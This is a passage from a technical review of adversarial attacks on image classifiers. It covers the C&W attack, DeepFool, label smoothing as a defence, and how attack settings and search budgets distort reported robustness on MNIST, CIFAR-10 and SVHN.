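The required c, however, rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 for the first classifier in the table and from 2.5 to 25 for the second. An attack with c fixed at 0.5 would succeed against the first classifier before the rescaling but not afterwards, even though its boundaries are in the same places.

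*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) makes the same point about two-class linear models without a bias term. Their accuracy at a given L2 distance depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and the best direction changes with the distance.

This matters for defences that make logits smaller. Goibert and Dohmatob prove that label smoothing is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. They argue that it helps by making the logit gradients of different classes more similar. But smaller gradient differences increase the distance only if the margin doesn't shrink by the same factor, and their condition for a successful attack has a 1 where the margin should be. Label smoothing may still move the boundaries, but showing that requires measuring distances or searching properly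 over c.

Another solution is a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) proposes dividing the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. The ratio is 1/2 for logits of 3, 2 and 1, and also for logits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

### DeepFool: repeating the linear formula

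DeepFool extends the closed-form distance to nonlinear networks. At the current image, it calculates the gradient of each logit and treats the network as linear with those gradients. It then uses the formula to find the nearest boundary of this approximation, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total change by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary instead of landing on it.

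On a linear model, DeepFool finds the smallest adversarial perturbation in one step, apart from the extra 2% it adds to cross the boundary and any pixel limits. Networks usually need fewer than three steps, according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. DeepFool has no constant c to choose, and rescaling the logits doesn't affect it, because each step's length is a logit gap divided by a gradient norm and both scale by the same factor.

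On a network, DeepFool doesn't necessarily find the smallest change. Suppose the margin along some direction is 3 − 2s − s², which reaches zero at s = 1. At s = 0, the margin is 3 and its slope is −2, so the linear formula gives a distance of 1.5. DeepFool takes that step and stops because the label has changed, although it has gone 50% too far. The distance term in the C&W objective would pull the image back towards s = 1.

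DeepFool still found smaller changes than an earlier search, the penalty method from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). On a LeNet trained on MNIST, DeepFool's average change was 20% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 25% for the penalty method, and it took 110 milliseconds per image instead of more than four seconds. On a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average change was 3.0% for DeepFool and 3.9% for the penalty method.

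### Measured distances on linear models

C&W results for models with no hidden layers are hard to find, and none has turned up for MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Goibert and Dohmatob attack a model labelled "MNIST Linear", but its clean accuracy of 98.0% suggests that it has hidden layers. These missing results matter less than they would for a network, because anyone with a linear model's weights can calculate the distances directly. Some older measurements also used searches similar to C&W.

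Szegedy and colleagues trained three softmax models without hidden layers on MNIST, each with a different weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The table also includes two small networks with two hidden layers each. The original results are root-mean-square changes per pixel, and multiplying them by √784 = 28 gives the L2 distances shown here.

| MNIST classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 distance |
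|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 92.6% | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 90.6% | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 80% | 3.9 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 98.4% | 1.6 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 98.5% | 1.8 |

The accuracies are for test images, but the distances are for training images. Using cross-entropy shouldn't matter much for the linear models, since the search is exact when the loss is convex. The search aimed for particular target classes, so the distances may be larger than those to the nearest wrong class.

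The two networks made far fewer errors than the best linear model but were about as easy to fool. Among the linear models, stronger weight decay more than doubled the distance but lowered accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. The scale of the weights has no effect on distance, so the weight decay must also have changed the directions of the templates.

A bound from Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, suggests which directions are best. Take a linear classifier that separates two equally common classes without error, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average images of the classes. Averaging the distance formula over all the images cancels the bias and leaves

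$$\text{mean distance}=\frac12\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_2)\;\le\;\frac12\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2.$$

Therefore, if two classes have similar averages, no training method can produce a linear classifier that is both perfectly accurate and hard to fool. The bound is looser for a classifier that makes errors. The mean distance is greatest when w points along the difference between the two averages, as it does in a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class whose average image is closest.

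Strong weight decay seems to push linear models in this direction. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, trained logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s on MNIST, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7. They say that training from scratch with weight decay gives roughly the same weights. Their model was 96% accurate on clean images and 41% accurate under FGSM with an L∞ limit of 0.25, compared with 98.4% and 1% for an earlier model by Goodfellow and colleagues. Apart from pixel limits, FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a two-class linear model, so a better search would not explain the difference. These accuracies aren't comparable with the L2 distances above.

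Fawzi and colleagues also measured two-class linear support vector machines, which are trained to leave a wide gap between the classes. Their attack is close to C&W but uses the unsquared distance. They scaled each image to an L2 norm of 1.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Mean distance to the boundary | Mean distance to the nearest image of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | 93.0% | 0.08 | 0.72 |
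| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | 78.7% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The MNIST classifier looks twice as robust largely because of the scaling. On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, an MNIST digit has a norm of about 9 and a CIFAR-10 photograph about 30, so the distances become roughly 0.7 for MNIST and 1.2 for CIFAR-10, and the order reverses. Relative to the distance between images of different classes, the two results are nearly the same, at 11% for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result covers only two of the ten classes, and no comparable measurement has turned up for SVHN.

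Random noise had to be much larger than the adversarial changes to alter the labels. Fawzi and colleagues found the largest noise that changed the label no more than 1% of the time. Its average norm was 0.97 on MNIST and 0.94 on CIFAR-10, about 12 and 24 times the adversarial distances. In an image with n pixel values, typically only about 1/√n of a random change points towards the boundary, so the ratio should roughly double from MNIST's 784 values to CIFAR-10's 3,072. A linear model's robustness to random noise is therefore weak evidence that it has no nearby adversarial examples.

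Researchers disagree about how visible the adversarial changes are. Fawzi and colleagues call the changes that fool their MNIST classifier hardly perceptible. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the changes needed to fool linear models on MNIST as large, easy to see and roughly similar in appearance to the weights of a nearest-centroid classifier. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the distance varied greatly with weight decay in the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

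## What did the study of all three datasets and model types measure?

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) tested label smoothing as a defence in *Adversarial Robustness via Adversarial Label-Smoothing*, and the comparison of datasets and architectures was a by-product. The study also circulates as *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, and in that version's abstract they claim that smoothing in general improves robustness.

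The study used four untargeted attacks: FGSM, DeepFool, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM repeats small FGSM steps within a distance limit, so it is close to PGD without a random start. The study also attacked undefended copies of each classifier for reference.

### The undefended classifiers

The table gives accuracies before and after each attack. The last column uses the largest L∞ limit tested with BIM, which is 0.4 for the first three rows and 0.2 for the other two.

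| Undefended classifier | Clean | C&W | DeepFool | BIM, ε = 0.05 | BIM, largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Linear | 98.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 77.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST LeNet | 99.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet | 63.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 88.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| SVHN LeNet | 88.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 11.7% | 0.0% |

All five C&W accuracies are close to zero, as expected for an attack with no distance limit. The BIM results show that the remaining accuracy comes from failed searches. BIM reduced every classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, so practically every test image has an adversarial example within BIM's limit. The C&W attack could have returned any of those examples, but it didn't find one for up to 3.1% of the images.

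C&W accuracy is therefore a poor basis for ranking the classifiers. The MNIST Linear model and the CIFAR-10 ResNet both have a C&W accuracy of 1.5%, but under BIM at ε = 0.05 the Linear model's accuracy is 77.6% and the ResNet's is 0.3%. The SVHN LeNet has the highest C&W accuracy of the five, but it is far easier to fool at ε = 0.05 than either MNIST model.

### Limits of the comparison

Goibert and Dohmatob tested a linear classifier on MNIST, LeNet on all three datasets, and ResNet on CIFAR-10. These are five of the nine possible combinations, and no dataset has results for all three classifiers.

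The "Linear" model probably has hidden layers. The abstract lists linear models and multilayer perceptrons (fully connected networks with hidden layers) separately. The description of the experiments, however, lists only perceptrons, LeNet and ResNet-18, while the tables use the label "Linear". The model's clean accuracy of 98.0% is also well above the 92.6% of Szegedy and colleagues' best linear model.

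The DeepFool results would also be very hard to explain if this model were linear. Apart from pixel limits, DeepFool needs only one step on a linear model, but with heavy smoothing it left this one with 68.3% accuracy. The study therefore most likely compares a perceptron with LeNet on MNIST, and LeNet with ResNet on CIFAR-10.

The paper restricts itself to L∞ attacks, but it doesn't give the norm that its C&W attack minimised, the number of iterations, the learning rate, the confidence κ or the method for choosing the trade-off constant c. The attack was probably the L2 version rather than the L∞ one, since most attack libraries of the time offered L2, but this is a guess. The paper also doesn't report perturbation distances, so readers can't convert its C&W results into accuracy at a chosen perturbation limit.

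According to a footnote, the C&W attack ran for too few iterations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN LeNet because it is slow on a large network, and more iterations "would have broken the models". These are two of the three set-ups outside MNIST, and the first is the only ResNet in the study.

### Four ways to smooth a label

An ordinary training target gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing replaces it with

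$$q=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,q',$$

where y is the ordinary target, α is the amount of probability to move, and q′ says which classes receive it. Goibert and Dohmatob tested the standard choice of q′ and three new ones. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class always keeps 0.9, and the rest goes as follows.

| Method | Where the remaining 0.1 goes | Gap that training penalises |
|---|---|---|
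| Standard | about 0.011 to each wrong class | correct logit minus the average wrong logit |
| Adversarial | all to the class with the smallest logit | correct logit minus the smallest logit |
| Boltzmann | mostly to classes with small logits | correct logit minus a weighted average |
| Second-best | all to the wrong class with the largest logit | the logit margin itself |

"Adversarial" here refers to the labels. The method leaves the images unchanged and picks the smoothed label that makes the training loss as large as possible. Boltzmann smoothing has a temperature setting, and it matches the adversarial method at zero and the standard one at infinity. All four methods change only the loss function, so training takes no longer than usual, which is a large part of their appeal because adversarial training is much slower.

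The cross-entropy loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match the target, so smoothing puts a ceiling on the logit gap that training rewards. With standard smoothing at α = 0.4, the correct class should get 0.6 and each wrong class 0.044. The ideal gap is then

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4/9}\approx 2.6.$$

Adversarial smoothing has the same ideal output, because repeatedly raising the smallest logit eventually makes the logits of all the wrong classes equal. Any difference between these two methods must therefore come from images that the network can't fit exactly, or from the course of training. The ideal output for second-best smoothing at α = 0.4 instead gives the top two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a logit margin of only ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The C&W loss is built on this same margin, so it seems odd at first that this method gives the highest C&W accuracy in the study.

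### The case for smoothing as a defence

Goibert and Dohmatob give two reasons why smoothing should help. One is that it moves the decision boundary to a region with few data points, so fewer images are close enough to be pushed across it.

They illustrate this with points on a line. Class 1 covers −1 to 1 and class 0 covers only −1 to 0, and both are most common near 0. If two thirds of all points belong to class 1, the two classes are equally common everywhere below 0, so any boundary from −1 to 0 gives the same clean accuracy of 2/3. The standard optimal classifier puts the boundary at 0, where the data are densest, whereas adversarial smoothing with α = 0.1 puts it at −0.589. Against an attacker who can move each point by 0.25, accuracy is 37.5% with the boundary at 0 and about 53% with the boundary at −0.589.

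The example is less persuasive than it looks, because moving the boundary below −1 gives a classifier that predicts class 1 for every input. Its clean accuracy is still 2/3, and no attack can lower it. The most robust classifier in this toy problem ignores its input, so a boundary that moves in that direction doesn't show that the classifier has learned more about the data.

The other explanation, discussed earlier, is that smoothing makes the logit gradients of different classes more similar. It leaves out that smoothing also shrinks the gap between the logits.

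The experiments show large gains against attacks with a fixed perturbation limit. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Boltzmann smoothing with α = 0.4 raised accuracy at ε = 0.05 from 9.0% to 45.0% under FGSM and from 0.3% to 26.5% under BIM. Clean accuracy barely fell and sometimes rose. One exception was the CIFAR-10 LeNet with adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4, where it fell to 14.8%.

### C&W results for the defended classifiers

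The next table gives the C&W accuracies in percent. Each cell for a smoothing method lists the results for α = 0.005, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Classifier | None | Standard | Adversarial | Boltzmann | Second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Linear | 1.5 | 1.3 / 2.5 / 3.1 | 1.4 / 5.6 / 7.3 | 1.4 / 3.5 / 5.9 | 1.7 / 7.1 / 0.7 |
| MNIST LeNet | 2.6 | 2.2 / 4.6 / 5.8 | 2.0 / 4.2 / 8.4 | 1.8 / 4.6 / 6.2 | 1.6 / 12.8 / 47.4 |
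| CIFAR-10 LeNet | 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 1.5 | 2.9 / 8.7 / 15.9 | 2.2 / 9.8 / 20.5 | 1.9 / 8.9 / 23.1 | 6.3 / 17.3 / 10.6 |
| SVHN LeNet | 3.1 | 0.6 / 4.4 / 4.4 | 1.0 / 3.9 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 4.5 | 0.9 / 6.2 / 5.2 |

Most of these adversarial accuracies are still below 10%. The large ones are 47.4% for the MNIST LeNet with second-best smoothing and up to 23.1% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Neither is convincing evidence of robustness, because other attacks in the same study produced adversarial examples that C&W did not.

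For the MNIST LeNet, BIM at ε = 0.4 reduced accuracy to 7.2%, so the C&W attack failed on at least 40% of the test images even though adversarial examples existed. For the ResNet with Boltzmann smoothing, DeepFool reduced accuracy to 3.2%, so C&W failed on at least 20% of the images. Goibert and Dohmatob say they used too few iterations in this set-up and others.

The trend with α on the ResNet is also suspicious. As α increases under standard smoothing, C&W accuracy rises from 2.9% to 8.7% to 15.9%, whereas DeepFool accuracy is 7.3%, 4.9% and 5.7%. DeepFool doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but C&W needs a larger c when they shrink, as it does on a linear model. If the search over c was short, or c was fixed, heavier smoothing would raise C&W accuracy without moving any decision boundary. This can't be confirmed without the missing settings, and DeepFool left 33% accuracy on the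 ResNet with adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4, more than C&W did, which doesn't fit this explanation.

The ranking of the two attacks reverses on the MNIST LeNet. With adversarial smoothing at α = 0.4, DeepFool left more than half of the images correctly classified, while C&W left only 8.4%. Since neither attack has a distance limit, the lower figure is always the better estimate of adversarial accuracy.

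As a baseline, Goibert and Dohmatob used adversarial training on an equal mixture of clean images and FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, which is a weaker method than training on PGD examples. The paper's tables exist in two versions, which agree on every C&W result given so far but differ on the adversarially trained models.

| Adversarially trained classifier | C&W, one version | C&W, other version |
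|---|---|---|
| MNIST Linear | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| MNIST LeNet | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 LeNet | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | not given | 5.2% |
| SVHN LeNet | 0.0% | 19.5% |

The SVHN LeNet version that C&W reduced to 0.0% accuracy kept 41.9% under BIM at ε = 0.05, but only 1.4% at ε = 0.2. C&W could reduce accuracy further than BIM at ε = 0.05 because it could make changes larger than 0.05. The C&W figure alone therefore doesn't show that the classifier resisted small changes better than large ones.

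In the other version, accuracy was 19.5% under C&W and 0.7% under BIM at ε = 0.05. Almost every image therefore had an adversarial example within 0.05, yet C&W failed on nearly a fifth of them with no limit on perturbation size. The C&W results alone would suggest that this version was the more robust of the two, but it was much less robust at ε = 0.05.

Goibert and Dohmatob's tables don't fully support their conclusion that at least one kind of smoothing beats adversarial training for every attack except FGSM. On the MNIST LeNet under BIM at ε = 0.05, adversarial training scored about 97% in both versions, and no smoothed model passed 95%.

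### Label smoothing without noise

Other researchers have tested label smoothing with stronger attacks, though on their own networks and mostly with the standard method. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, were also hoping to replace adversarial training with something cheaper. They start from the ratio that Goibert and Dohmatob's gradient argument leaves incomplete:

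$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_k}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_k\|_1}.$$

The estimate adapts the earlier distance formula for linear models to L∞ and applies it to a network. It is rough. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicts 54.97% accuracy, and the accuracy under an FGSM attack on the cross-entropy was 56.22%. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, it predicts 56.73%, but the accuracy under the same attack was 95.25%.

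Still, it separates smoothing's effect on the gradients from its effect on the gap. On MNIST, Shafahi and colleagues found that smoothing alone shrank the gradients in the denominator, but the gap in the numerator also shrank sharply, and robustness fell slightly. Adversarial training also shrank both, but it shrank the gradients much more than the gap.

The attacks match. The table shows MNIST accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.3 under 40-step PGD, with either the cross-entropy or the C&W loss. "Noise" means adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the training images.

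| Training on MNIST | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, C&W loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing 0.2 | 99.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Smoothing 0.95 | 99.21% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Noise only | about 99% | 11–12% | 18–20% |
| Smoothing 0.2 and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% | 79.55% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 93.20% | 93.9% |

The zeros are hard to reconcile with Goibert and Dohmatob's BIM results. Their MNIST LeNet with standard smoothing at α = 0.1 kept 70.0% accuracy at ε = 0.2 and 68.9% at ε = 0.4. Doubling ε should reduce accuracy far more than that, so BIM had probably stalled. Shafahi and colleagues used a random starting point and 40 steps, and accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.3.

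Combining smoothing with noise gave much better results, and Shafahi and colleagues present the combination as a serious rival to adversarial training. On MNIST, it remained well behind adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network with heavy smoothing and noise kept 53.93% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a limit of 8/255, compared with 45.84% for an adversarially trained network. Switching the attack to the C&W loss cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 40.68%, below the adversarially trained network's 46.90%. This 13-point drop from changing only the loss suggests that the first attack was too weak.

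A related defence that penalises large logits directly showed the same weakness. Its accuracy fell from 52.30% to 40.94% when Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000. They acknowledge that it is less robust than adversarial training against strong white-box attacks, and stress its advantages in speed and clean accuracy.

### Better starting points

Fu and colleagues ran the most thorough retest. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a WideResNet-34-10, a residual network with more filters per layer than usual. They smoothed the labels so heavily that the correct class kept a probability of only 0.19, with 0.09 for each of the others. The ideal logit gap is then ln(0.19/0.09), or about 0.75. Consistent with this, the network's logits ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with about −5 to 15 without smoothing.

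The table compares this network with an adversarially trained one. All the attacks have an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps, C&W loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
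| Auto-PGD, adaptive step size | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

The smoothed network looks much more robust than the adversarially trained one under ordinary PGD. It also has better clean accuracy, and its training took almost no extra computation. But the PGD results give reason to doubt its robustness, because twenty small steps reduced accuracy less than ten larger ones, and less than the single step of FGSM. A longer search within the same limit should do at least as well, so the small steps must have moved the attack in unhelpful directions.

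Output diversified initialization (ODI), which chooses starting points at which the network gives varied logits, then reduced accuracy to 0.15%. In this experiment, ODI used the same loss, number of steps and step size as the PGD attack that left accuracy at 74.10%, and differed only in its starting points and number of restarts. MultiTargeted, which restarts from random points and aims at a new class each time, left accuracy between those two figures. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy was less than two percentage points lower under ODI than under the same PGD attack.

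The original C&W algorithm's results also depend on where it starts. The smoothed network's accuracy fell from 37.83% to 8.49% when the attack started from a black image instead of the original image. The same change barely affected the adversarially trained network (43.14% to 42.12%) or one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training (52.73% to 51.29%).

Fu and colleagues' settings weren't ideal for finding small changes. They fixed c at 0.1 and apparently used a confidence κ of 50, which a network with a logit range of less than 1 can never reach. The attack therefore kept moving images further past the boundary, and may have moved some of them beyond the distance limit unnecessarily.

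They also took adversarial examples made on an undefended network and showed them to the defended ones, with no further changes.

| Examples made on an undefended network | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| C&W | 9.23% | 85.19% |

This may be the strongest evidence against smoothing as a defence. PGD with access to the smoothed network's weights left its accuracy at 74.83%, while an attack made without that access reduced it to 8.15%. Access to the weights can't make the best possible attack weaker, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples because the smoothed network's gradients didn't lead to them. The table shouldn't be read too precisely, though. TRADES had an accuracy of 88.63% on the transferred PGD examples, higher than its clean accuracy of 84.92%, which suggests that the two figures come from different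 sets of images.

Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing brings no real or stable robustness. They still think it is worth trying where weak protection is enough, because it takes little computation and defeats the most common attacks. That advice is questionable given their transfer results, since an attacker needs only an ordinary network trained on similar data to get past the defense.

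### How smoothing misleads an attack

Researchers agree more on the symptom than on its cause. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, attribute it to the two parts of the margin loss. An attack can fool the classifier by lowering the correct class's logit or raising a wrong one. If the gradients of these two parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one, even when it leads away from the nearest adversarial example.

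The illustration has a single input, which starts at 0 and can move by up to 2 in either direction. The correct logit falls steeply to the right, so the attack moves the input toward +2. The wrong logit also falls in that direction, and the predicted label is still correct at +2. The only adversarial examples are on the left, where the wrong logit rises.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern in several CIFAR-10 defences and identified label smoothing as a major cause. Against four such defences, PGD worked better when it ignored the correct class and only raised the largest wrong logit than when it used the full margin loss. Against a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin loss worked better, as expected. Their own attack starts with one part of the loss at a time, then switches to the full margin. On six of the 17 defences tested, it lowered accuracy by over two points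 more than the best earlier single attack.

This is relevant to the C&W attack, which uses the same margin. Its search over c changes the weight of the whole margin relative to distance, but not the balance between the two logits, so a better c can't correct a misleading direction. Starting from a different point can correct it, which fits the results with the black image. Fu and colleagues consider the explanation too absolute and object that it leaves out how smoothing produces the imbalance, though they admit they haven't found the reason either.

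Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) argue instead, in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training images. Adversarial examples remain a little further out, but the gradients near the images no longer point towards them.

Naseer and colleagues' experiment is useful for comparison because, like Goibert and Dohmatob's, it uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained the model on single-step adversarial examples from distant random starting points and changed only the amount of smoothing. Accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% without smoothing to about 75% with it, a gain they regard as false robustness. Most of the gain disappeared when they trained on ten-step attacks instead.

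### Smoothing as an aid to adversarial training

Robustness researchers still use label smoothing to supplement adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks tend to show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on attacked test images falls. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), softer labels reduce this problem and raise the best accuracy reached, although there is no unified explanation of why. These labels often come from another network's predictions instead of a fixed formula.

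Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that unusual or mislabelled training images are part of the answer. An attack increases the difficulty of learning these images more than it does for typical ones, so the network memorises their labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on attacked test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. Removing hard images helped, but it is hard to know how many to remove. Lee and colleagues therefore keep them all and smooth each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. This limits memorisation while the network still trains on adversarial examples.

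## How much do the attack's settings change the reported accuracy?

A weak C&W search leaves more images correctly classified, which raises the reported accuracy even though the classifier is the same. Five settings control how hard the attack searches: the starting value of the trade-off constant c, the number of search steps over c, the learning rate, the number of iterations in each step, and the rule for stopping early. Carlini describes every setting in the released code as a trade-off between the attack's strength and its speed.

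Running fewer iterations makes the attack faster. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, considers the number of iterations impractical for training a robust model. Even for evaluation, Goibert and Dohmatob ran fewer iterations on two of their five classifiers.

### The original budget and a library's defaults

In the attack code of its Perceptron benchmark, Baidu (2019) uses much smaller defaults than Carlini's original code.

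| Setting | Carlini's code | Baidu's library |
|---|---|---|
| Starting c | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Search steps over c | 9 | 5 |
| Largest c the search can reach | 100,000 | 100 |
| Iterations per search step | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Maximum iterations per image | 90,000 | 5,000 |

MindSpore's *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* lists the same starting c, search steps, iterations and learning rate as Baidu. An attack run "with default settings" may therefore use 90,000 iterations per image or 5,000.

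### The starting c and the search steps

Baidu's code, like Carlini's, multiplies c by ten until one value succeeds, so the starting value and the number of steps together set the largest c. Whether 100 is large enough depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier, the critical value was 2m/g², where m is the logit margin and g is the gradient norm. Since the distance to the boundary is D = m/g, this is the same as

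$$c=\frac{2D^2}{m}.$$

For a network, this is accurate only to an order of magnitude. An image with a margin of 10 needs c = 0.018 if its adversarial example is at distance 0.3, and c = 0.8 if it is at distance 2. Both values are well within the smaller search's range.

The smaller search works less well when the logits are small. Fu and colleagues' heavily smoothed network had an ideal margin of about 0.75, which at distance 2 would require c = 10.7. Baidu's search would fail at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, then succeed at 100 with no steps left. Carlini's would also reach 100, but would then have three steps left to lower c to about 21. This refinement doesn't change the distance on a linear model, but on a network, a c that is nearly ten times too large can lead the search to an adversarial example farther away than necessary. The accuracy with no distance limit would be correct, but the accuracy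 at a given distance could be too high. With a margin of 0.05, the image would need c = 160, and the smaller search would fail.

A lower starting value doesn't necessarily make the attack more thorough either. Starting at 0.001 with only five steps gives a maximum of 10. Starting at 0 is worse, because multiplying 0 by ten still gives 0.

When Baidu's code searches for c in ten or more steps, the last step reuses the smallest c that has worked so far. If none has worked, that value is still infinity, so the last step is useless.

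### Why a small budget flatters MNIST classifiers

The learning rate and the number of iterations determine how far the attack can move a pixel. Black pixels have to move the farthest. They start at about w = −7.6 in Carlini's code and at −7.25 in programs that shrink the pixel scale by a factor of 0.999999. A black pixel becomes 10% grey at w = −1.1, so it has to move at least 6.15 units.

Adam moves w by roughly the learning rate per step, so covering this distance takes about 615 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 1,230 at 0.005 and 6,150 at 0.001. The next table shows where two pixels end up after a single run of Adam at that speed.

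| Iterations × learning rate | Distance w can travel | Black pixel ends at | Mid-grey pixel ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 0.01 | 100 | any value | any value |
| 1,000 × 0.005 | 5 | 0.011 | above 0.99 |
| 500 × 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0000014 | 0.73 |
| 500 × 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.52 |

These estimates err on the slow side. The gradient grows as a pixel leaves the flat end of the curve, and Adam then takes steps larger than the learning rate because its running average of squared gradients lags. In the best case, this could cut the number of steps by more than half. The default of 1,000 iterations at a learning rate of 0.005 is therefore borderline for MNIST, and may well be enough for many images. But 500 iterations at 0.001 is far too few, because even at three times the expected speed, a black pixel would only reach about 0.00001.

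A small c slows changes to black pixels further. Adam adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides each step by. At w = −7.25, the slope of the tanh curve is about 10⁻⁶. If the pixel changes the margin by one logit per unit of brightness and c is 0.01, its gradient is also about 10⁻⁸, so Adam moves it at about half speed. The search over c starts with small values, so its early steps are the least able to brighten a black background.

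With black pixels effectively frozen, the attack has to rely on the grey pixels at the edges of the pen strokes. If a digit has 60 mid-grey pixels and each can change by 0.23, the largest possible L2 change is 0.23 × √60, or about 1.8. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 1.76 for random targets on their MNIST network, and it could change every pixel. A search confined to the edges would probably succeed on some digits and fail on others, which could easily be mistaken for partial robustness.

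CIFAR-10 does not have this problem. If all 3,072 values of a photograph started near mid-grey, the same 500 steps could move the image a distance of 12.8, while the average needed for random targets was 0.33. On CIFAR-10, the steps are more likely to be too large. Adam's first step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes a mid-grey value by 0.005. Across the whole image, that gives a distance of 0.28, most of the way to a typical adversarial example. A smaller learning rate gives finer control near the boundary. A learning rate of 0.001 can therefore be sensible for CIFAR-10 but much too small for MNIST, unless the number of iterations rises to compensate.

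### Early stopping

Early stopping saves time, but it can also end a search that has barely begun. Baidu's code checks the loss after every tenth of the iterations and stops Adam if the loss hasn't fallen by at least 0.01% since the previous check. With 1,000 iterations, the first comparison comes at iteration 100.

In an MNIST image reduced to pure black and white, each pixel changes by about one millionth after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.005. If each unit of brightness shifts the margin by 0.3 logits on average, all 784 pixels together lower a margin of 10 by about 0.0002, or 0.002%. The rule would stop the search, even though the gradients point in a useful direction and would soon become larger.

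Ordinary MNIST digits have grey edges, which usually let the loss fall fast enough to pass the check. The example matters more for defences that threshold the image first. It also shows that the settings interact, because cutting the number of iterations brings the first check forward and may end an already short search even sooner.

### The same networks under two settings

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, report C&W results for two groups of settings, which makes their effect on accuracy easy to see. Their defence limits the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most the layer's weights can amplify a change in its input. They derive the limits from Lyapunov theory, a branch of control theory about stability.

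The attacks targeted fully connected networks on MNIST and versions of AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Both groups of settings used 500 iterations. The ranges cover three versions of the defence.

| Network | Starting c 0.01, learning rate 0.001 | Starting c 0, learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 38.2% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, weight decay | 31.8% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, Lyapunov defence | 37.5–47.0% | 95.1–97.5% |
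| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 26.5% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all spectral norms below 1 | 28.1% | 44.1% |
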